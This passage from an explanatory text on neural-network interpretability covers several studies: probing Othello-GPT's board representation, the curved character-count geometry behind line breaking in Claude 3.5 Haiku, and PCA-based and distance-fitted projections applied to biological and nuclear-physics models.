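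A concept vector reflects whatever the example photos have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits in the CEO photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues later measured this same weakness by changing the dataset.

### From black and white to mine and yours

The board game Othello is the best-known case of a label that seemed obvious but proved awkward. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

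*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no board and no rules. The next move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games could not explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of all possible games still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

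The researchers tested whether the model represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, only somewhat better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe leaves some doubt about whether the model or the probe computed the board.

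In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model with different labels, classifying each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Label | Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
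| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The first probe failed because it was linear, and whether a disc is black depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black whenever m × t = 1. Suppose the activation contains m and t. A linear probe for black computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The results for the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do the results for the two white cases, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore work, although a nonlinear one can multiply m by t.

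The choice of inputs could have hidden this problem. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so an analyst who used only those positions would have found a good linear probe for black discs and had no reason to look further.

Interventions supported the new label. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The original method averaged 0.12 errors but adjusted the activations step by step using the nonlinear probe, whereas the new method needed only an addition in each layer. They also found components of the model that use only the current player's past moves or only the opponent's, as one would expect if the model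 represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

The better labels, "mine" and "yours", also fit the rules of Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so these labels let it use one rule for both. Anyone who knows Othello could have suggested them by considering what predicting legal moves requires, rather than the black and white that people see on the board.

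What counts as a natural label can depend on the observer. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while someone who knows that gravity depends on the squared distance would look for the square and call it linear.

Later work has strengthened and refined the result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. Garg calculated an accuracy floor for the Othello probes using a predictor that is given who placed each disc and how long ago, but never changes a disc's colour. This predictor was right 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white scored 74% in Garg's version, so it gives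 no evidence that the model tracks colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which is 92% of the way from its floor to a perfect score.

Researchers have also probed for other labels. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect which discs have just changed colour. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the fact that squares and colours are separate concepts, a distinction that is lost when each square has its own unrelated probe. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders to study how the model responds to moves that break the rules.

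The board representation explains only part of the model's behavior. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have shortcuts for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

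### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

A person thought of a better label in the Othello work, but in a later study of a much larger model, an unsupervised method produced the better labels after the researchers' own ideas had failed.

Many documents, including old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. A language model that continues such a text must predict when a new line starts. People can see how much room is left, but the model receives only tokens, which are words or parts of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its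 space and full stop. It doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

The team first tried to understand this with probes and patching (copying activations from one run of the model into another), partly to test whether they could manage without unsupervised features. They made little progress. In hindsight, they had three problems. They did not know what to look for, and some of their probes were for a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately. They did not know where to look, because they didn't expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. And they began with probes that treat a quantity as a position along a single direction in the model's activations.

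They understood the subject, since anyone can count characters, but they didn't know how the model divides up the task.

They then used a dictionary of ten million features, made with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For the aluminum example, they drew a graph showing how features increased or reduced the activity of other features on the way to the prediction. In the graph, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line together activated features for the distance from the limit. These combined with features for the planned next word to produce the line break. The graph separated the quantities that the first probes had mixed.

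The team saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but reading the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. To find out, the researchers needed inputs in which they controlled the relevant quantities, so they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

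They averaged each feature's activity over these texts at every character count, the number of characters since the last line break. The average activity of ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One, for example, was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped, so two features were active for most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

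### A good linear probe and a curved representation

After choosing character count as the quantity to study, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations after layer 1. The probe had an R² of 0.985, but the model does not represent the count as a position along a straight line.

A linear probe can recover a quantity perfectly even when the activations lie on a curve. For example, if a count t runs from 0 to 4π and each value has the activation (cos t, sin t, 0.1t), the points rise in a spiral of two turns. A linear probe that multiplies the third number by ten recovers t exactly (R² = 1). But a linear formula that predicts all three numbers from t explains only about 18% of their variance, because most of the variance comes from the first two numbers, which trace a circle.

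In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) propose this reverse prediction as a test. In a simulation, they trained linear probes to recover two hidden numbers from the activations of small networks. Once a network had about 100 units, the probes worked almost perfectly even if its weights were random. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for a large random network and 0.99 for one that had learned the task with a penalty on large weights. A low reverse score rules out a mainly linear representation but doesn't show what is there instead, because a useful curved representation and a lot of unrelated variation can both lower the score.

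An R² of 0.985 would also leave a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. An error of that size matters when the question is whether a word fits. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar error with a different kind of probe that had a separate output for each of the 150 counts.

To see the shape of the representation, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens with the same character count, which removed most of the variation due to the words. They then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Within these components, the averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a spiral in the first three. PCA on individual activations would have given different components, because those activations also encode the words and much else.

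The ten features divide this curve into overlapping stretches. When the team rebuilt the activations from these features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Any point between two features is roughly a mixture of both, which is how ten features can describe 150 counts. Dictionaries of other sizes had features with very similar ranges, so the division is not specific to one dictionary, though some features split further by line width.

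### What the curve is for

The researchers give two reasons why a curve works better for the model than a straight line. The first is that neighbouring counts must be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight line, spacing 150 points that far apart would require very large activations at one end. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbours apart without large activations.

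The second reason is that the model can rotate a curve. It has to compare the character count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. It does this in attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head weights each earlier token by how well its activation matches the current token's, after a learned linear transformation of both. Certain heads transform the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match with the previous line break is then strongest when the current line is nearly full. Before this transformation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Within one such head it reaches almost 1, according to the version of the paper that Gurnee and colleagues archived in 2026. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply the two values,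 and the product would keep growing without indicating where the line ends.

One such head is not precise enough, because its output is similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17, for example. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and together they distinguish all the distances that matter.

In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat surface can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on such a surface ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time. Some errors occurred because the model had predicted a different next word.

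### Testing the curve by intervention

As a first test of whether the model uses this curve, the researchers set the curve's components to zero in one early layer and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random dimensions. Deleting the curve had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that the curve's dimensions don't carry much other information.

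The second test was substitution. At the end of the aluminum example, where the count is 42, the team replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They made this substitution in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the preceding token so that the two counts were consistent. Changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This is stronger evidence than the deletion, because a deletion can disrupt a prediction in many ways, whereas the substitution changed it in the direction the new count implied. But the published substitution uses only one example sentence.

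The researchers also used their account to look for inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew the attention of these heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction substantially were mostly marks used in code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

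In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked a small model as it learned to break lines at one fixed width. Early in training, deleting the dimensions for the character count had no effect. As the curve formed, the same deletion did more and more damage, and at about the same time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. This is consistent with the model using the curve to predict line breaks, though the model was small and the text synthetic.

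### When a concept has no scale

In both Othello and line breaking, the model used a different variable from the one that seemed natural to the researchers, and they could not tell from a failed probe which of their assumptions was wrong. The right variables were easy to understand once found. We can't conclude from these cases that models generally use concepts people can name, because researchers are more likely to finish and publish a study when they find such a concept.

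The line-breaking analysis was laborious even after Gurnee and colleagues had found the variables. They say that studying the geometry directly takes a lot of researcher time, and they expect it to be hard to do correctly for complex concepts that are difficult to parametrize (describe with a few numbers). Character count is about as easy to parametrize as a concept can be, because a program can compute it for every token. The researchers could then sort the activations by count, average them and look at the curve. Evolutionary distance also has a scale, though biologists did a great deal of work to construct one. There is no agreed scale for sorting inputs by irony or legal relevance.

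For such concepts, the features may be the best description available. The team regards this as a real achievement but thinks it carries a "complexity tax", because the features break one curve into many pieces and the researcher must keep track of how the pieces interact. They would like unsupervised methods that find the curves themselves. They also suspect that better automatic labels, with help from AI agents, would have made their own work faster, especially in areas where answers are harder to check than a character count.

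## Choosing the projection

A projection plots each activation by its scores along a few chosen directions. In the weather network's middle layer, the direction (1, 1, 0) shows temperature and (1, −1, 0) shows pressure, so two analysts who choose different directions can draw quite different pictures of the same activations. Methods of choosing the directions differ mainly in what the analyst must supply. PCA needs only the activations. Other methods also need a class for each input, a second set of inputs or a table of distances, and supplying these usually takes knowledge of the subject.

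### Components and averages

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the activations:

C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

Here hᵢ is the activation for input i, n is the number of inputs and h̄ is the average activation. For a direction v of length 1, the variance of the scores along v is vᵀCv, and the first component is the v that makes this largest. In the weather network, the variance is 18 along temperature, 2 along pressure and 1 along the coast direction, so temperature came first.

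An analyst who can sort the inputs into K classes can average the activations within each class and run PCA on the averages, μₖ. The matrix is then

M = (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

where μ̄ is the mean of the class averages. Variation that has nothing to do with the classes shrinks in the averages, so it has less influence on the components. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find the curve for character counts, with one class for each of 150 counts. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, describes a variant that takes the differences between pairs of class averages and extracts their main directions. If it includes every pair, it finds the same directions.

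With two classes, only one direction is left, the difference of means:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

In the weather network, the reports with falling pressure, A and C, average (6, 4, 1), and those with rising pressure, B and D, average (4, 6, 1). The difference is (2, −2, 0), which is exactly the pressure direction. Temperature and location cancel out because each class has one warm and one cold report, and one coastal and one inland report. The earlier probe used only A and D, so it lacked this balance.

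Some researchers run PCA on the differences within matched pairs of inputs, and the result depends heavily on whether the calculation removes the difference that the pairs share. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference from all the differences. In the weather network, every pair that differs only in whether pressure is falling or rising, such as A and E, has the difference (2, −2, 0), so this step would leave only zeros. PCA could still find the direction if the concept were stronger in some pairs than in others. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that keeps the shared direction by flipping the sign of each difference at random. Researchers have reported that the plain difference of means often finds better directions than PCA on pairs, and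 the subtraction may be one reason.

A difference of means can also perform as well as a trained probe. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the difference of means and a linear probe both scored 0.946 at detecting named concepts in the activations of Gemma 2, a small language model. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *PoolBench* (2026), logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier) did at least as well as the difference of means on easy concepts but worse on hard ones, perhaps because it has more freedom to fit chance patterns.

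### Subtracting a background

An analyst who can't label the inputs may still be able to find a second set of inputs with the same uninteresting variation. In *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use such a background set to choose the direction v of length 1 that maximises

vᵀ(C_X − αC_Y)v

C_X is the covariance matrix of the inputs of interest, and C_Y is the covariance matrix of the background. The number α sets how heavily the method penalizes directions in which the background varies. When α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA.

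Suppose a meteorologist collects background reports with steady pressure, in which temperature and location vary as much as in the original four. The quantity to maximise is 18 − 18α for temperature, 2 for pressure and 1 − α for the coast. Pressure comes first if α is above 8/9, and temperature still comes first if α is smaller. As α becomes very large, the method keeps only directions in which the background hardly varies. Sofroniew and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the main directions of emotionally neutral text from their emotion directions.

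Abid and colleagues demonstrated the method on raw data rather than on a network's activations. They placed handwritten zeros and ones on photos of grass, and ordinary PCA showed differences in the grass. With 5,000 other photos of grass as the background and α = 2, the zeros and ones formed two clusters. Photos of bikes or the sky worked about as well, so the background only has to vary in roughly the same way as the grass behind the digits.

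Their other examples required more knowledge of the subject. One used 270 sets of measurements of 77 proteins, taken from mice that had received electric shocks. Some of the mice had a form of Down syndrome. PCA showed no clear groups, probably because sex, age and other natural differences dominated. Contrastive PCA mostly separated the mice with Down syndrome from the others when the background was 135 sets of measurements from mice that had not received shocks. A background that included many mice with Down syndrome could also have removed this difference, so someone had to know which animals were suitable controls.

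The analyst must also choose α. Abid and colleagues' software tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, groups those that give similar projections and shows the user one plot from each group. This saves time, but a user who picks the plot with the clearest clusters needs to check those clusters on inputs that did not influence the choice. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) proposes a method that doesn't require the user to set α and can subtract several backgrounds at once. The paper uses it, for example, to look for what distinguishes fearful faces from faces showing several other emotions.

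### Fitting a projection to known distances

When experts know how far apart the inputs should be, they can look for a projection in which the distances between activations match the known distances. Goodfire fitted such a projection to Evo 2 and cites a method from linguistics as a similar approach.

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, although "store" stands right next to "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the activations of language models contain these distances. Their structural probe is a matrix B, chosen to minimise

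Σ (1/|s|²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The first sum runs over sentences and the second over pairs of words in a sentence. Here d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j, and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. The formula uses |s| to keep long sentences from dominating the total.

The probe compares the number of links between two words with the squared distance between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, says this performed considerably better in practice than using ordinary distance, and there is a geometric reason to expect it. Suppose three words all depend on a fourth. Each is one link from the fourth and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, each pair of the three would have to lie on opposite sides of the fourth, which is impossible. With squared distances, the fourth word can be at (0, 0, 0) and the others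 at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Squared distances can fit any tree exactly if there are enough dimensions.

Hewitt and Manning found good projection matrices for the models ELMo and BERT but not for simpler baselines. When they connected the words that were closest after projection, the resulting trees resembled the ones people had drawn. Researchers still use the method. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies it along with an extension, the Polar Probe, that predicts the type and direction of each link.

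Goodfire replaced the grammatical tree with the tree of life and the squared distance with an angle. It describes its loss as an error in the predicted distances plus an error in reconstructing the activations. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, writes out a loss of this form for a model of single cells. In the notation used here, it is

z = W(h − b)

d̂ᵢⱼ = β arccos(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

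L = Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² + η Σ ‖W⁺zᵢ + b − hᵢ‖²

For Evo 2, h is a species' average activation, and W projects h − b to ten dimensions. The cosine similarity of two projected species gives the angle between them, which β converts to units of evolutionary distance. The first part of L penalises differences between this distance and dᵢⱼ, the distance on the biologists' tree. The second part, weighted by η, maps the ten numbers back to the full space using the pseudoinverse W⁺, the standard substitute when a matrix has no true inverse. Without this part, Goodfire could not have estimated how much of the activations' variance the subspace explains.

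When there are more dimensions than points, a linear projection can generally send the points anywhere. Activations in the 32-layer version of Evo 2 have 4,096 dimensions, and Goodfire had just over 2,400 species, so a close fit to the training species is weak evidence about the model. The result on held-out branches of the tree is much stronger evidence. In the reproduction, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2*, the correlation was only 0.504 even on the training species. Because a linear projection has so much freedom, this low correlation suggests that the fitting fell short. A different choice of species is very unlikely to explain all of it.

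### What labels and good inputs are worth

PCA can miss a difference between two classes even when nothing else in the activations varies systematically. The spiked covariance model, a standard model in statistics, shows when this happens. In this model, the variance is the same in every direction except a few (here, one), where it is larger.

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and an analyst has 500 inputs in two equal classes. The class means are at m and −m, with |m|² = 1, and random noise adds a variance of 1 in every dimension. The true variance is then 2 along m and 1 in any perpendicular direction. With unlimited inputs, PCA would find m. But with only 500, chance patterns in the noise produce a variance as large as about (1 + √2)², or 5.8, in some directions, and PCA returns one of these instead of m.

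How well PCA does depends on the ratio of dimensions to inputs, γ, and the strength of the difference relative to the noise, s = |m|²/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. PCA needs s to be above √γ. Here γ = 2 and √2 is about 1.41, but s is only 1. Above the threshold, the cosine between PCA's direction and m satisfies

cos² = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives this formula in slightly different notation. The formula becomes exact as the numbers of dimensions and inputs grow in a fixed ratio. In this limit, the cosine tends to zero below the threshold, but a small overlap would remain with 500 inputs.

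If the analyst has labels, the difference of means gives

cos² = 1 / (1 + γ/s)

The two formulas differ only in the factor 1 − γ/s², which reflects how much is lost by having no labels. With s = 1, the labelled direction has a cosine of 0.58 with the true one. The sign of a new input's score along it would give the right class about 72% of the time, compared with 84% for the true direction. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, prove that no other use of the labels does better in this model. Below the threshold, if m could point in any direction, no method can do much better than guessing without labels, according to results that *Sparse PCA* (2024) summarises. An analyst who knows that the difference involves only a few of the 1,000 numbers has extra information to use.

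Now suppose the analyst matches the inputs on topic, length and other distractions, and this cuts the noise variance to 0.25. Then s = 4, well above the threshold.

| Noise variance in the chosen inputs | Method | Cosine with true direction | Accuracy on new, unmatched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PCA | near 0 | about 50% |
| 1 | Labelled difference of means | 0.58 | 72% |
| 0.25 | PCA | 0.76 | 78% |
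| 0.25 | Labelled difference of means | 0.82 | 79% |

PCA on the matched inputs does better than the difference of means, which uses labels, does on the unmatched ones, so good inputs can partly replace labels. Good inputs also help PCA more than they help the difference of means. Cutting the noise variance to a quarter divides the number of inputs PCA needs to pass the threshold by 16, while for the difference of means it has the same effect as using four times as many inputs.

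PCA is only a partial replacement because it returns a direction without a name, so someone still has to look at some inputs to learn what the direction separates and which end is which. A few labels can help a lot, since Lelarge and Miolane found that the first ones improve accuracy much more than later ones. Their model also favors PCA because it spreads the noise evenly in all directions. Real activations vary strongly with topic or temperature, so PCA may return one of those instead, even with unlimited inputs.

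### A helix of protons and neutrons

PCA works best when the inputs vary in only one respect, as they did in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), which trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and then examined what the networks had learned. The researchers chose nuclear physics because physicists already had good approximate theories to compare with the results.

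A nucleus has Z protons and N neutrons. Its most important property in the study was its binding energy, the energy needed to break it into separate protons and neutrons. Physicists have approximated this since 1935 with the semi-empirical mass formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

Here A = Z + N, and physicists fit the coefficients to measurements. The first term grows with the nucleus's volume. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth, the asymmetry term, lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The last term, δ, accounts for pairing, which makes nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons more stable.

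This formula does not account for the "magic numbers", which include 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Nuclei with a magic number of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. The nuclear shell model explains this by placing protons and neutrons in shells that are full at the magic numbers.

The networks were not given any of this theory. Each possible value of Z and N was represented by its own embedding rather than as a quantity. An embedding is a list of numbers, which here started out random and changed during training. At first, the embedding for 41 protons was no more likely to resemble the one for 40 than the one for 90. The data covered 3,363 nuclei and up to ten properties, including binding energy, radius and the energy needed to remove a proton or neutron.

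Kitouni and colleagues ran PCA on the embeddings. They didn't need class averages or a background set, because each number had one fixed embedding. The neutron numbers formed a helix in the first three components. They lay in order along its axis, roughly the first component, and circled that axis in the other two. The proton numbers formed a similar shape. A network trained on values from the semi-empirical formula instead of measurements produced a cleaner helix.

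PCA can produce waves from data that have none, so the researchers tested whether the components mattered to the network. They kept only the first few components of the embeddings or of a later layer, set the rest to zero, converted the result back to the full space and ran the remaining layers. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy. This shows that the leading components contain most of the information the network uses for this prediction, but not that their helical arrangement matters.

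### Changing the helix

To learn what the shape does, the researchers fitted this curve to the embeddings:

r(t) = R[cos(2πft + φ)u + sin(2πft + φ)v] + Pta + r₀

Here t is the number of protons or neutrons, R is the radius, f is the number of turns per proton or neutron, φ is the starting angle and P sets the length along the axis. The direction a points along the axis, u and v are perpendicular to it, and r₀ is the starting point. They then changed one property of the helix at a time, ran the network on the altered embeddings and plotted the predicted binding energy divided by A.

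| Change to the helix | Effect on predicted energy per particle | Suggested term of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer or shorter | roughly constant shift up or down | volume |
| 50% wider or narrower | arcs become sharper or flatter | asymmetry |
| Two or three times as many turns | arcs repeat | none |

The arcs arise because, for a given number of neutrons, the binding energy per particle peaks at some number of protons and falls off on both sides. This fall is a parabola in the asymmetry term, and the radius of the helix seems to set how steep it is.

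These interventions are better evidence than the plot, because changing the shape altered the predictions in a way that physicists can interpret. The fit was selective, because the researchers chose the part of the curve that looked most like a helix. For the network trained on the formula, they used only nuclei with 40 to 120 neutrons and 25 to 80 protons so that a constant radius would work. They also wrote that they did not yet fully understand how the embeddings led to the output.

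The helix also depends on how the network is trained. It appeared only when binding energy was one of the properties the network had to predict. A network trained without the usual penalty on large weights arranged the numbers in a continuous line but not a helix, with somewhat comparable accuracy on new nuclei. The researchers suggest that the penalty favours a curve around zero because it keeps the numbers apart while the embeddings stay small. A helix is therefore one good way to store this information, but not a property of nuclei themselves.

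The researchers also noticed that the embeddings ordered the numbers along the first component and separated even numbers from odd ones. Networks with stronger versions of these patterns made smaller errors on new nuclei. However, the researchers compared groups of networks trained on different shares of the data. More data could have improved both the patterns and the predictions, so the correlation doesn't show that the patterns themselves help.

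### Matching components to theory

The researchers next studied the layer just before the output. The prediction is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each component contributes separately. They calculated the value of each component and of each term in the physicists' formulas for every combination of Z and N, then looked for component-term pairs with a high cosine similarity.

The first component matched the volume term. The seventh alternated between even and odd numbers and matched the pairing term. The fifth had a staircase pattern that no term of the semi-empirical formula explains, but it resembled a correction from the shell model:

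b₁P + b₂P², where P = xy/(x + y)

Here x is the distance from N to the nearest magic number, y is the same distance for Z, and b₁ and b₂ are fitted coefficients.

Some of the matches are more informative than others. Many smooth quantities that grow with the size of the nucleus resemble one another. If the values of A were evenly spread, for example, the volume and surface terms would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A high score for the first component therefore can't show that it represents volume rather than surface. The staircase is more distinctive, because its steps must fall at particular numbers. But Kitouni and colleagues judged the matches by eye as well as by score, and did not compare them with the best matches that irrelevant formulas would give.

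The researchers also used software that searches for equations to derive a new formula from the components. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV (thousand electronvolts), compared with 8,000 for the semi-empirical formula on the same data. Searching for an equation directly from the data did worse. However, the new formula contained a sine of a mixture of Z and N, and the researchers considered it less interpretable than the semi-empirical formula.

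Someone who didn't know nuclear theory could have run PCA, seen the helix, removed the minor components and stretched the fitted curve. But dividing the predictions by A required knowing that the volume term dominates and would otherwise hide the arcs. The researchers also needed theory to link the radius to the asymmetry term and to list the terms for the comparison. Someone who didn't know the magic numbers would have seen only a staircase in the fifth component. Theory also provided a control, since the researchers could train a network on the semi-empirical formula and know what there was to find.

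### From a familiar theory to a forgotten one

Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025), two of whom were on the team, explained the helix more fully in *The DNA of nuclear models*. They trained a simpler network on binding energy alone and plotted the protons and neutrons together, which gave a double helix.

Their explanation starts with the two largest terms of the formula. The volume term needs Z + N, which the network can get by adding the positions along the axis. The asymmetry term needs (Z − N)², which stays the same when Z and N both increase by one. The network can therefore reuse the same solution all along the axis, which a circular pattern allows. If the angles around the axis are ωZ and ωN, then

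cos ωZ cos ωN + sin ωZ sin ωN = cos ω(Z − N)

so products of the coordinates can give a quantity that depends only on the difference. The network has no step that multiplies coordinates directly, but its nonlinear layers can achieve much the same result.

To test this, Richardson and colleagues froze the later layers and altered the helix. Stretching its axis scaled the volume term, and changing its radius scaled the asymmetry term, as they expected. They also trained a network on artificial data that contained only these two terms and treated protons and neutrons alike, and its double helix was nearly symmetric. This supports their view that electrical repulsion between protons makes the helix lopsided in real data.

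The more useful discovery came from the layer before the output. The first three components were mostly smooth functions that resembled known terms. The smaller ones were irregular, but their sum was close to

F(Z) + G(N)

where F depends only on the number of protons and G only on the number of neutrons. Robert Jaffe and colleagues had derived the same pattern in 1969 from relationships between the energies of neighbouring nuclei, in work that began as Jaffe's undergraduate project. The researchers thought it had since been forgotten.

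This pattern implies a prediction that Richardson and colleagues could test without the network. A nucleus shares F with neighbours that have the same number of protons, and G with those that have the same number of neutrons. It shares neither with its diagonal neighbours, which differ in both numbers. For the test, they corrected the prediction of WS4, a leading physics model, for each nucleus using the model's errors on adjacent nuclei.

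| Adjacent nuclei used for the correction | Typical error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| All eight | 207 |
| Four with the same Z or the same N | 175 |
| Four that differ in both | 277 |

Using half of the neighbours worked better than using all of them, and the diagonal neighbours alone were almost useless. A more elaborate correction, based on up to 24 nearby nuclei, reduced the error to 115 keV. This improvement is much stronger evidence than a cosine match, because the pattern improved predictions of measured energies that the researchers had withheld from the correction.

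The new study also showed how the training task affects a projection. Magic numbers stood out in the earlier networks' embeddings but not in the new ones. The researchers think this is because the earlier networks were trained on separation energies (the energy needed to remove particles), for which shells matter more. Shell structure still appeared in the layer before the output, so an analyst who examined only the new embeddings might have concluded that the network had not learned about shells.

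Some studies from 2026 build the low-dimensional description into the network, so that less needs to be projected afterwards. *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling* (2026) describes a network with a separate part for local corrections, which gives each proton number and each neutron number a single value. The researchers looked for bends in these values using second differences:

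e(N + 1) − 2e(N) + e(N − 1)

The researchers ignored the overall level and slope because other parts of the network can absorb those without changing the prediction. The bends near magic numbers corresponded to extra binding, as shell theory predicts. They interpreted the variations among light nuclei as leftover local structure rather than shells.

*Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) fixes the form of the mass formula before training. The formula is a weighted sum of quantities from the theory of nuclear symmetries, and the network learns only how the weights vary with N and Z. The model's error on validation data was 412 keV. Physicists can read such a model term by term, but they must choose the terms first, so it is less likely to reveal one they had not considered.

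A third network, described in *Optimizing artificial neural networks for dipole strength predictions in light nuclei* (2026), leaves more to training. It predicts how nuclei respond to electric fields and learns a three-dimensional embedding for each proton number. On average across 100 separately trained networks, elements with similar numbers of protons generally had embeddings close together. Scandium was the clearest exception, with an embedding far even from those of its neighbours, calcium and titanium. A physicist would have to examine the measurements to find out whether scandium nuclei behave differently or the data for them are unusual.

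## Checking that the pattern is not made by the method

An expert who chooses the inputs, the layer and the projection can, without any dishonesty, keep changing them until a plot shows what theory predicts. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the curve that looked most like a helix, and a meteorologist using the GraphCast tool can move the circle to another trough in seconds. Expertise makes the problem worse in one way, because an expert can think of plausible explanations for more shapes.

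An analyst who compares a label with the first 20 principal components in each of 12 layers computes 240 correlations. At the usual significance threshold, one in 20 tests on pure noise gives a false positive, so about 12 of the 240 would look significant even if the network had learned nothing.

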